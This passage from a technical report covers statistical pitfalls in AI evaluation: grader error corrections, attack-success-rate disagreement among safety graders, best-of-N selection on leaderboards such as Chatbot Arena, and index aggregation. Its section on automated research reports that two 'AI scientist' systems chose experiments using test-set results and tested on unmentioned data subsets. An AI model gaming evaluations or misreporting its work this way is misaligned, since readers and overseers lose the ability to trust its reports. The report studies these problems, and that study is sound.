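Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of models. They treated a random 10% of the votes as known, used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 to grade the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. In three of the six combinations of grader and model pair, the nominal 90% intervals from raw grades never contained the true win rate. PPI++ had close to 90% coverage, with intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true rate but were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out little. The graders were weak, and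 their grades seem to have added little or nothing, since the 41 to 49 known human votes alone would give an interval of about 23 to 26 points by the usual formula.

Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++ for its precision, while Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it works even when the calibration sample has a different true rate of harmful outputs. Suppose the calibration outputs came from a model that is harmful half the time. The first grader would flag 47.5% of them, 2.5 points too few. PPI would then raise the new model's estimated rate from 12% to 14.5%, although its true rate is 8.2%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 8.2%, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity were the same for both models. PPI++ is therefore better when humans can grade a random sample of the outputs being evaluated, and the Rogan–Gladen correction is better when only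 an older sample is available. Both methods treat human grades as the truth, so they reproduce any errors in those grades.

### When the grader's errors differ between models

A language-model grader may detect one model's mistakes more easily than another's. Suppose two models both have a true harm rate of 8.2%, but the first grader's specificity is 0.95 on model A and 0.90 on model B. It reports 12.0% for A and 16.6% for B. An evaluator who corrects both rates using the grader's error rates on A gets 8.2% and 13.6%. The false gap grows from 4.6 to 5.4 points because the correction divides it by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J). A worse grader has a smaller J, so the gap grows more.

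*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case from the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is little better than chance.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
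|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made a wrong conclusion much worse. PPI++ gave the right direction but overstated the lead, and its interval just missed the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference in J between models, with intervals. If J is very low, the evaluator should weaken the claim, regardless of which method gives the most attractive estimate.

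Even if a grader has the same J on two systems, it can be wrong to correct both scores with the same error rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. The grader reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. J is 0.60 in both cases, so comparing J would not reveal the difference. Evaluators should compare sensitivity and specificity separately. This requires enough human grades of each model's outputs, which removes much of the saving from using an automatic grader.

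### Whether attack success rates are comparable

Safety testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts to obtain harmful output that a grader counts as successful. *What Counts as Attack Success?*, a 2026 comparison of eight graders on the same 1,040 responses from two models, found rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight rejected 918 responses and accepted 10, so the disagreement came entirely from the other 112. Humans judged 48 of the 1,040 responses (4.6%) to be successes. The rates for four of the graders follow from their error counts:

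| Grader | Successes missed, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| Word matching | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation gave a rate closer to the human figure than Llama Guard 3 did, but it found only 13 of the 48 successes. Its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out, though they might not on another model. A plausible overall rate is therefore poor evidence that a grader is accurate. The rate also depends on the cut-off, and one grader that scored responses from 1 to 5 gave a success rate of 4.6% with a cut-off of 3 and 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

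Other comparisons also find large disagreements between graders. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-4o counted 12.1% of 190 conversation turns as compliance with a harmful request and GPT-5.2 counted 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements about compliance, only GPT-4o counted the turn as compliance. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) used seven graders and found an overall kappa of about 0.23, with values for individual pairs as low as 0.03. Agreement rose to 0.81 on a subset chosen for high confidence, but that figure is a poor guide to agreement on the disputed cases. Agreement between graders also doesn't establish accuracy, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found kinds of harmful behaviour on which graders were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with humans.

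Even with perfect graders, some published success rates would not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported a rate of 89% for one method and 31% for another. For the first method, a request in effect counted as a success if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the second was scored on one response per request. Angell and colleagues showed through repeated sampling that extra attempts alone can raise such a rate greatly, so the difference is weak evidence about which method is more effective.

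The requests may also be mislabelled. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly violate the relevant policy for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. Before comparing rates from two studies, a reader should therefore check that both used similar requests, the same number of attempts and the same definition of success, and that the grader's error rates are known for each system. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that this kind of criticism does not measure how much evidence is missing. The error formula can provide part of that measurement when a study reports how often its grader was wrong, but few studies do.

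### Re-scoring outputs when the rubric is closed

Outsiders can correct some grading errors without seeing the rubric. If an evaluator releases the outputs with their individual scores, other people can grade a random sample under a public definition, without looking at the original scores. They can then apply PPI++, which needs only the two sets of grades, to estimate the rate under the public definition. This estimate cannot show whether the original grader made mistakes or followed a different definition, because both produce the same disagreements.

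If the evaluator releases outputs but only an overall score, outsiders can apply several public graders and have humans check a sample. Starting with the outputs on which the graders disagree saves work. In the comparison of eight graders, the 112 disputed responses included 39 of the 48 successes. But outsiders also need to sample the responses that every grader rejected. If they checked 100 of those 918 at random and found no successes, the group could still contain about 26 successes.

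Re-scoring has to cover each model separately, because a closed grader's errors may differ between models. It cannot recover runs that the evaluator discarded before releasing the outputs. Where re-scoring is possible, it helps a pooler choose a better value for ω, the allowance for a closed instrument's error in the earlier weighting formula. If re-scored results from several evaluations typically differ from the published ones by 4 points, that is some evidence for an ω of about 4.

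## Results left out by those who report them

Re-scoring can correct a wrong grade, but only if someone has released the output. If a developer never published a result, there is nothing to re-score and often no sign that the result existed. A developer can select results at several points, and may have a good reason at each one.

| Selection among | Example | Possible good reason |
|---|---|---|
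| Runs | Publishing the best of five runs | The other four crashed for reasons unrelated to the model |
| Model variants | Testing ten versions and releasing the one that scores highest | Only one version can become the product |
| Benchmarks | Leaving out tests on which the model trails | Those tests are broken or too easy |
| Subsets | Reporting only the text questions of a mixed test | The model cannot read images |
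| Settings | Reporting the prompt that worked best | Customers will use the same prompt |

A developer that tests five variants with four prompts on two subsets of a benchmark has 40 scores to choose from. Readers who see one score can't tell whether it was the only one measured or the best of 40. The best of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if the developer measured each one honestly.

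### How much the best of N scores overstates

Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants and publishes the highest score. Each score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ.

With two variants, the calculation is short. The higher of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The average is unbiased, so the inflation is half the expected distance. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of σ√2, and the average size of a normal value, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation:

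inflation for N = 2: ½ × σ√2 × √(2/π) = σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ

For larger N, let F(x) be the probability that a single error is below x. The highest error is below x only if all N errors are, which has probability F(x)^N. The difference between the expected highest error and the expected single error is then:

inflation = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, use this integral to prove that the best of two or more scores is biased upwards whenever the errors vary at all. The bias arises because F(x)^N is smaller than F(x) wherever F(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1. For normal errors, the bias is 1.54σ with 10 variants and 1.87σ with 20. Doubling the number of variants adds only 0.33σ because very large normal errors are rare.

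When scores have a heavy tail, the maximum keeps growing quickly as the number of variants increases. In a Pareto distribution with tail index α, the value that one result in N exceeds is proportional to N^(1/α). With α = 3, testing ten times as many variants multiplies that value by 2.15, whatever the starting number. The table gives the expected inflation in standard deviations.

| Number of variants | Normal errors | Pareto errors, α = 3 |
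|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.53 |

As the number of variants rises from 20 to 100, the inflation grows by a third with normal errors and more than doubles with Pareto errors. Pass rates are usually closer to the normal column, while speed-ups, costs and profits can be closer to the Pareto column.

Variants usually answer the same questions, so they share part of their error, which doesn't affect which variant scores highest. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the inflation is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. A model that scores 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 points. Publishing the best of ten such scores adds 2.8 points on average if the errors are independent, but 1.4 points if their correlation is 0.75. For the developer with 40 scores, the inflation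 would be 2.16σ with independent errors and 1.08σ with a correlation of 0.75.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues studied a real case of selection among variants on Chatbot Arena. The site turns its visitors' votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each model has a skill β:

P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + exp(βⱼ − βᵢ))

The site then rescales the skills to look like Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes against its rival, and one with a 17-point lead wins about 52%.

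Developers could test unreleased models on the site under invented names and decide afterwards which one to make public. No public list of these tests existed, so Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. Another 16 Meta variants appeared on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* states that the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

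A weakness of counting variants this way is that a model's answer about its origin can be wrong. For example, Singh and colleagues had to reassign some of the site's own experimental systems, which had responded that they were ChatGPT. They also had no access to the private variants' scores. The count is good evidence that Meta had many scores to choose from, but it does not show how much Meta's rating gained.

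Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B to measure the effect of chance directly. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It notes that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, of ±27 points for the higher score and about ±20 for the lower one, which it gives as 1054. These intervals imply a standard error of about 17 points for the difference, so a gap of 17 points is typical of chance. LMArena concludes that there is no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but it also supports the argument of Singh and colleagues, because a developer could publish the higher of two scores that differ only by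 chance, which with this much noise would add about 7 points on average.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. LMArena says they chose the spread between variants arbitrarily, and estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If each variant receives 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, its rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 would be about 14 points too high.

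Access is also disputed. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena replies that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that anyone can use the option, subject to capacity. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the critics work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena needs developers to keep submitting models.

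### A better model or a lucky score

The estimates of 100 and 11 points differ so much mainly because they measure different things. LMArena's 11 points are the part of the score that comes from luck. Singh and colleagues simulated variants whose true ratings differ, so the developer in their simulation picks a model that really is better than the average variant. A gain of 100 points from ten variants implies that the true ratings have a standard deviation of about 65.

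A published best score normally contains both. If the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of τ and each measured rating has a standard error of s, then:

expected lead of the best score over the average variant = 1.54 × √(τ² + s²)

share of that lead that is real = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The table uses a standard error of 10 points, which corresponds to about 1,200 votes per variant.

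| Standard deviation of true ratings | Expected lead of the best score | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| 65 | 101 | 99 | 2 |

Luck therefore matters most when the variants are nearly identical, and hardly at all when they differ as much as in the simulation. If some variants have fewer votes than others, their ratings are noisier, so one of them is more likely to win.

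New votes can remove the effect of luck even if nobody publishes the other variants' scores. If the winning variant had 1,200 votes before its release and receives 2,000 afterwards, and all of them count equally, a 15-point gain from luck shrinks to about 6 points. If only the votes after release count, none of that gain remains, although the new rating has its own error. The same method works for any benchmark if the developer chooses a variant on one set of questions and reports its score on another.

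Fresh votes do not remove the real improvement, and LMArena sees no reason to remove it, since it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. According to The Decoder, the operators also think it is good if private testing helps developers fit their models to the preferences of millions of people. But a variant that wins on the site is better at pleasing the site's voters and may not be better at other things. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on increasing shares of data from the site. Raising the share from 0% to 70% lifted the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and a language-model judge, so the gain on the real site might differ.

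Llama 4 is an example of a leaderboard entry that differed from the released product. The leaderboard's operators wrote in an April 2025 statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised for human preference. They then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry. More votes on the customised version would have made its rating more precise, but it would still not have been a rating of the model people could download.

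LMArena, now called Arena, has since changed its rules. It first promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under the current policy, updated in April (Arena, 2026), any score that includes votes from before release is preliminary until it has "enough" fresh votes, but the policy doesn't specify how many that is. A developer that launches a model early on the site must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The site also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that had quietly stopped appearing in battles, although the official list contained only 47.

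"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly recommends that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants. It also suggests a limit, such as three variants per developer at a time. Arena has adopted neither rule. Any developer may test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and stop a test unless the model is already public. Arena's new rules should remove most of the luck from a settled score, but readers still don't know how many variants a developer tried.

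### Benchmarks missing from a release

Omitted benchmarks are harder to count than omitted variants. A leaderboard's operator knows how many variants each developer has submitted, but when a developer runs a public benchmark on its own computers, nobody outside the company knows that it did.

Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026), in *GardenBench*, state that developers publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and withhold weaker results. Their example is a Gemini model for which Google reported 71.8% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, while other researchers measured 65.22%. Google did publish this score, so the example is weak evidence that developers withhold others. The claim is plausible, but Cummins-Mburu and colleagues do not count how many results developers leave out.

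Selection of this kind can easily produce an impressive table. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 12 benchmarks, and chance decides which scores higher on each. A given model has a 61% chance of leading on at least six. Its developer can then publish only six benchmarks, with its model ahead on all of them.

A developer can also use a different variant for each benchmark. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. An invented example shows the effect:

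| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70.0 |
| Variant B | 65 | 80 | 65 | 70.0 |
| Variant C | 65 | 70 | 75 | 70.0 |
| Best score on each test | 80 | 80 | 75 | 78.3 |

Every score in the last row is genuine, but no model averages 78.3. The variants have different strengths, so the inflation would occur even without measurement error, and retesting them would give the same result.

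Outsiders could estimate how often developers omit weak results by comparing successive releases. They would list the benchmarks a developer reported for its previous model, note which are missing for the new one, and look up independent scores. If the new model trails its rivals more often on the dropped benchmarks than on the others, the developer has probably left out weak results. A dropped benchmark alone is poor evidence of this, since the benchmark may be faulty, like SWE-bench Pro.

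Such a comparison needs independent results, which are scarce. The audit in *Evaluation Cards* by Reuel and colleagues covers 101,955 results (101,843 according to its abstract) for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, the results come from only one party, though this is often an independent leaderboard rather than the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of the agentic results and 12.5% of the general ones, but only 0.8% of the safety results. Developers' omissions are therefore probably harder to notice in agentic tests than in safety tests.

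When several parties do report on the same model and benchmark, Reuel and colleagues give two very different rates of disagreement. The denominators explain most of the difference:

| | Cases compared | Scores differ by more than 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Model-benchmark pairs with results from several parties | about 900 (1.8% of 49,865) | about 65 (7.2%) |
| Groups in which several organisations report the same metric | 181 | 94 (51.9%) |

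When two parties report on the same benchmark but use different metrics or different parts of it, their scores can't be compared. Such a pair probably counts towards the 900 without being able to count towards the 65. The 181 groups contain only results with a common metric. One pair can include several metrics, which would explain why there are more diverging groups than diverging pairs. The relevant figure for how often two organisations disagree when they report the same thing is 51.9%.

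Even 51.9% is a rough guide, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling error and some of the gaps on short tests may be due to chance. The 181 groups are also a tiny and unrepresentative part of the records, and the rate could be very different for results that nobody has repeated.

Disagreement between reports does not prove selection either. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on MMLU in one report and 48.8 in another because the evaluators used different test software. Readers can recognise such a cause only if the reports describe the settings, but 96.5% of the combinations in Reuel and colleagues' audit lack at least one basic setting. For the 180 pairs with results from both the developer and someone else, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the others' records contained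 16.6% on average.

### AI scientists that select on test results

Software can now also select which results to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which plan experiments, run them and write the paper. The researchers invented a task so that the systems could not rely on remembered answers. In this task, a hidden rule determines whether a sequence of coloured shapes is acceptable.

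Machine-learning researchers normally train a model on one part of their data, use a second part (the validation set) to choose between versions, and measure the chosen version once on a third (the test set). Both AI scientists broke this separation by using test results in the internal reward that determines which experiments they report. The reward favoured experiments with strong test results even when their training or validation results were weak.

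The best-of-N formula gives the likely size of the error. Suppose a system runs ten equally good experiments, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on a test set of 1,000 examples. Reporting the one with the best test result would likely overstate its accuracy by about 2.2 points, or less if the experiments share errors. If the system chose the experiment by its validation results instead, the test result would not have this bias.

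Luo and colleagues also tested whether the systems chose benchmarks selectively. They gave the systems 20 datasets under coded names, with the best previous result on each, and asked them to choose four. The systems tended to pick either datasets with high previous results, which were the easier ones, or the first few on the list. Picking the first few is careless, but it gave no systematic advantage here because the order was random. The systems also sometimes tested their methods on a subset of the data, or on data they had made themselves, without mentioning this in the paper. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the systems deliberately chose flattering metrics.

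These flaws were almost undetectable in the finished papers. A language model that judged whether a project contained one of them was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. The experiment covers two systems and one artificial task, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But it shows that automated research has a practical advantage over human research, because the software can record every run, including those left out of the paper.

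### What registration and shared records can expose

Evaluators can create a similar record by registering their tests. Before testing, an evaluator gives a third party a dated list of the models, benchmarks, settings, number of runs and main score. Afterwards, the evaluator must report a result for each entry or explain why it is missing. A reader who finds ten registered variants and one published score knows that N is 10 and can estimate the possible inflation as 1.54σ.

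Registration also limits choices that produce no separate result. If evaluators name the main score and the subset in advance, they can still report others, but readers can see which ones were added later.

Few AI evaluations have a registration that outsiders can find. *Evaluation Cards* includes a field for a link to one, and the field was empty for all 635 benchmarks. A lack of templates is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Reuel and colleagues cite a proposed registration protocol called Prep-eval.

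A register doesn't show tests that nobody registered, so a developer can run a public benchmark privately and register the "planned" test only if the score is good. Registration is much more reliable when someone other than the developer controls the test. The operator of a leaderboard, or the owner of a private set of questions, sees every attempt and can publish how many there were. Even then, a developer could practise on a similar test of its own and submit only the model variant that did best.

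A rule against retraction also prevents developers from withholding a score once a test begins. Arena already applies this rule to public models. Extending it to unreleased models might reveal developers' plans through their test results, or lead them to stop submitting early versions. Publishing only the number of variants that a developer tested, beside the score of the model it released, would avoid most of these problems and still give readers the N they need.

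Shared databases make it harder to replace or hide a result that is already public. Every Eval Ever, the database that Batzner and colleagues describe, held more than 200,000 results in May 2026, for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record shows who ran the evaluation and whether they developed the model. Each run has its own identifier, so repeated and conflicting runs stay visible, including both scores for LLaMA 65B. Nobody can alter an accepted record, and contributors have to mark corrections and retractions openly. If a developer leaves a benchmark out of its announcement and someone else has run it, a reader can find the score in the database.

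The database accepts incomplete records because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results. Its automatic checks cover the format and required fields, but they cannot establish that a score is correct or that the contributor submitted every run. *Evaluation Cards* takes its results from the same database, so it has the same gaps, and agreement between the two does not independently confirm a result.

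Contributing to the Every Eval Ever database is also voluntary. If contributors mainly upload their successes, adding more results will make the pooled average more precise but won't remove the bias. Anyone pooling the results would then have to infer the missing ones from patterns in the published ones, for example with a funnel plot.

Only someone who can withhold something developers want, such as publication or a purchase, can make them disclose every run. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require full logs and code for AI-generated research and actively check them. A large customer or a regulator could ask a model's developer for its logs and code too. This would work best if the testing software wrote the log automatically and sent it to a third party during the run, since a developer that assembles its own log afterwards can leave runs out.

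## Choices made by those who compile an index

An index can mislead even if developers disclose every run and graders make no mistakes. The people who compile it still decide which benchmarks to include, how to scale and weight them, and how to handle missing scores. Any of these decisions can change which model comes first.

### Which benchmarks enter

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) took the scores of 55 models on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, and re-ranked the models by average score on different selections of those tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the 70 gave top threes that differed from one another. Someone choosing four tasks could therefore have put any of six models first without changing any scores.

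Many of the 55 models were variations on one design, so their averages were probably close together and their ranks changed easily. A model with a large lead would keep its rank under more selections. But the top models on a current leaderboard can also be close together. In September 2026, the top six on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index were within six points of one another.

A benchmark that enters an index may itself be a poor summary of what it covers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues call their measure of how evenly a model performs across a benchmark HARMONY. If the benchmark has k groups of similar questions, group i contains a share wᵢ of the questions, the model's accuracy on it is aᵢ, and its accuracy on the whole benchmark is ā. Each group gets a share pᵢ that shrinks quickly as its accuracy moves away from the average:

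pᵢ ∝ wᵢ exp(−((aᵢ − ā)/b)²)

HARMONY = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln k

The pᵢ add up to 1, and b sets how quickly they shrink. If a model has the same accuracy on four equally large groups, HARMONY is 1. If it scores 60% on three of them and 20% on the fourth, the average is 50%, the fourth group gets almost no share, and HARMONY falls to 0.79. Across 36 models, benchmarks with a low average HARMONY tended to have HARMONY scores that varied more from model to model (a correlation of −0.79). A single column of an index may therefore summarise one model fairly but be misleading for another.

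HARMONY can be 1 even when a model does much better on one part of a benchmark than on another. If a model scores 90% on one half and 30% on the other, both halves are equally far from the average of 60%, so they get equal shares and HARMONY is 1. A compiler who reports HARMONY should therefore also publish the group scores.

### Scales, weights and near-duplicates

A benchmark's influence on a ranking depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores. If models range from 88% to 92% on one benchmark and from 20% to 60% on another, equal weights give the second ten times as much influence. Rescaling can even this out, but the result then depends on the method. In this invented example, the two benchmarks have equal weights:

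| Model | Exam | Office tasks | Plain average | Rescaled average | Rescaled after a fourth model joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 40 | 67.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Q | 94 | 55 | 74.5 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| R | 90 | 60 | 75.0 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

R leads on the plain average. If the compiler rescales each benchmark so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, Q leads, because its four-point advantage over R on the exam is large relative to the exam's five-point range. Adding a weak fourth model, which scores 50 on the exam and 40 on the office tasks, widens the exam's range to 45 points. The four-point gap then counts for much less, and R leads again.

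Artificial Analysis converts the Elo ratings from AA-Briefcase to index scores using a fixed range, and freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so models added later cannot change its score. The disadvantage is that models added at different times have ratings based on different sets of opponents. The zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. The company sets GPT-5.5 (medium) at 1000, and setting it at 1100 with the same conversion would raise nearly every model's index score by 0.75 points without changing their order.

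Compilers also choose how to count partial credit. On AutomationBench-AA, GPT-6 Astra completes 68.5% of objectives on average, with broken guardrails scored as zero, but finishes every objective in only 41.6% of workflows. Artificial Analysis uses the first figure in the index, where it adds 3.4 points. The second would add 2.1. The closest rivals Artificial Analysis lists are Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3 on the first measure, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on the second.

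Near-duplicate benchmarks raise the weight of the ability they share, just as splitting a benchmark in two doubles its weight, but without any visible decision by the compiler. Grouping benchmarks into categories with fixed weights limits the problem, but the overlap can cross categories. In version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, Terminal-Bench 4.0 belongs to coding (10%) and Terminal-Bench-Science to science (15%). Both require an agent to work at a command line, so that skill affects a quarter of the index. That may be what a user wants, since the scientific tasks also need scientific knowledge. A compiler who thinks two benchmarks measure largely the same thing can have them share a single weight.

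### How many tasks a developer would have to rig

The averaging rule also determines how easily a developer can push a model to the top by training it on the test questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat a leaderboard as an election in which tasks are voters, models are candidates, and training on a task's questions is like bribing a voter. They assume that this training can only raise the model's scores on the chosen tasks and leaves its other scores and all its rivals' scores unchanged. They then calculate the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to train on to put the model first.

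With the mean, the developer needs enough total gain to close the gap to the leader:

sum of the k largest possible gains ≥ number of tasks × (leader's mean − own mean)

The best tasks to target are those on which the model does worst. If the index uses the median, the model has to reach the highest median of any rival on about half the tasks, and scoring above that level adds nothing.

Whether a mean or a median is easier to rig depends on how much training on a task raises its score. Suppose a model scores 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.8 on ten tasks, for a total of 6, while the leader has a total of 7 and a mean and median of 0.70. If training raises a task's score to 1, the developer needs to train on two tasks to overtake the leader's mean and three to match its median, since the middle two scores would then be 0.65 and 0.75. If training raises a score only to 0.70,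 the developer needs six tasks to match the mean but four to match the median, since the middle two scores must then both reach 0.70.

Gordienko and colleagues assumed that training raises a score to 1, and did the calculation for every model on two leaderboards. One ranks 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The other ranks 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). The table gives the number of tasks for the median model.

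| Rule | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if it matches or beats each rival on at least half the tasks. A model's mean win rate is the share of models that it matches or beats on a task, averaged over tasks. Mean win rate was the hardest rule to rig on both leaderboards.

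But the median model ranks far below the top, and developers of strong models have the most to gain from cheating. On BBH, training on five tasks or fewer would put about 1% of models first under the mean or the median, 0.5% under the mean win rate and 0.3% under pairwise majority. For models near the top, then, the mean win rate had no clear advantage over pairwise majority. As with other rank-based summaries, adding a model can also reorder the rest. Partly for this reason, HELM, a large collection of language-model tests that first used the mean win rate, used mean scores for a new leaderboard in 2025.

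### Missing scores and latent ability

Index compilers seldom have every score. If a model scores 80, 60 and 20 on three benchmarks and the 20 is missing, averaging the other two gives 70 instead of 53. Counting the missing score as zero gives 47. Artificial Analysis mostly avoids missing scores by running the tests itself. It retries failed requests up to 30 times and does not publish results that persistent failures have made invalid.

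Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers models from several years, many of which never took the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method behind it, uses 179 models and 38 benchmarks. That makes 6,802 possible scores, of which only 1,324 (19%) were available. The method treats ability as a latent quantity, one that nobody observes directly and that has to be estimated from the scores:

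expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α is how steeply scores rise with ability, and it is smaller for benchmarks whose tasks vary widely in difficulty. A computer adjusts every C, D and α until the formula's predictions match the known scores as closely as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values.

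Adding the same amount to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs a reference point. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses a different scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150 on that scale.

Missing scores play no part in the fit. Suppose two models both have an ability of 2. One took only an easy test (D = 1) and the other took only a hard test (D = 3). Both tests have a slope of 2, so the models score 88% and 12%. A plain average would put them far apart, but the formula gives both an ability of 2.

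This works if a score is missing for a reason unrelated to whether the model did better or worse than its ability predicts. Leaving out a weak model's result on a very hard benchmark does little harm, because the formula already predicts a score near zero. Leaving out disappointing results, however, biases the estimate. Suppose a model with an ability of 2 takes eight tests of difficulty 2 and slope 2, and scores 60% on four and 40% on the others. All eight scores give an estimated ability of 2.0. If the developer publishes only the four scores of 60%, the estimate is 2.2. On the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models improve by 0.55 a year, so the omission adds the equivalent of more than four months of progress to the estimate.

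The index excludes models with results on fewer than four benchmarks. Changing that limit hardly affected the findings, but the model in the example has four results and would be included. Epoch AI's own test runs protect better against selective reporting, because the developer doesn't decide whether to report them.

The estimate can also be biased without selective reporting, because the formula gives each model a single ability score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. If a model is strong at coding and weak at images but has been tested only on coding, its estimated ability will be too high.

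### One ability or several

Factor analysis can help show how much a single number leaves out. It looks for a few unobserved abilities, or factors, that would explain why the same models tend to get the same questions right. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using answers from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard of six benchmarks.

| Structure | Assumption | Misfit (RMSEA) | Prediction (AUC) | Mean error |
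|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | One unrelated ability per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Single | One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Hierarchical | A general ability that acts through benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Correlated | One ability per benchmark, related to one another | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Bifactor | A general ability plus a separate one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
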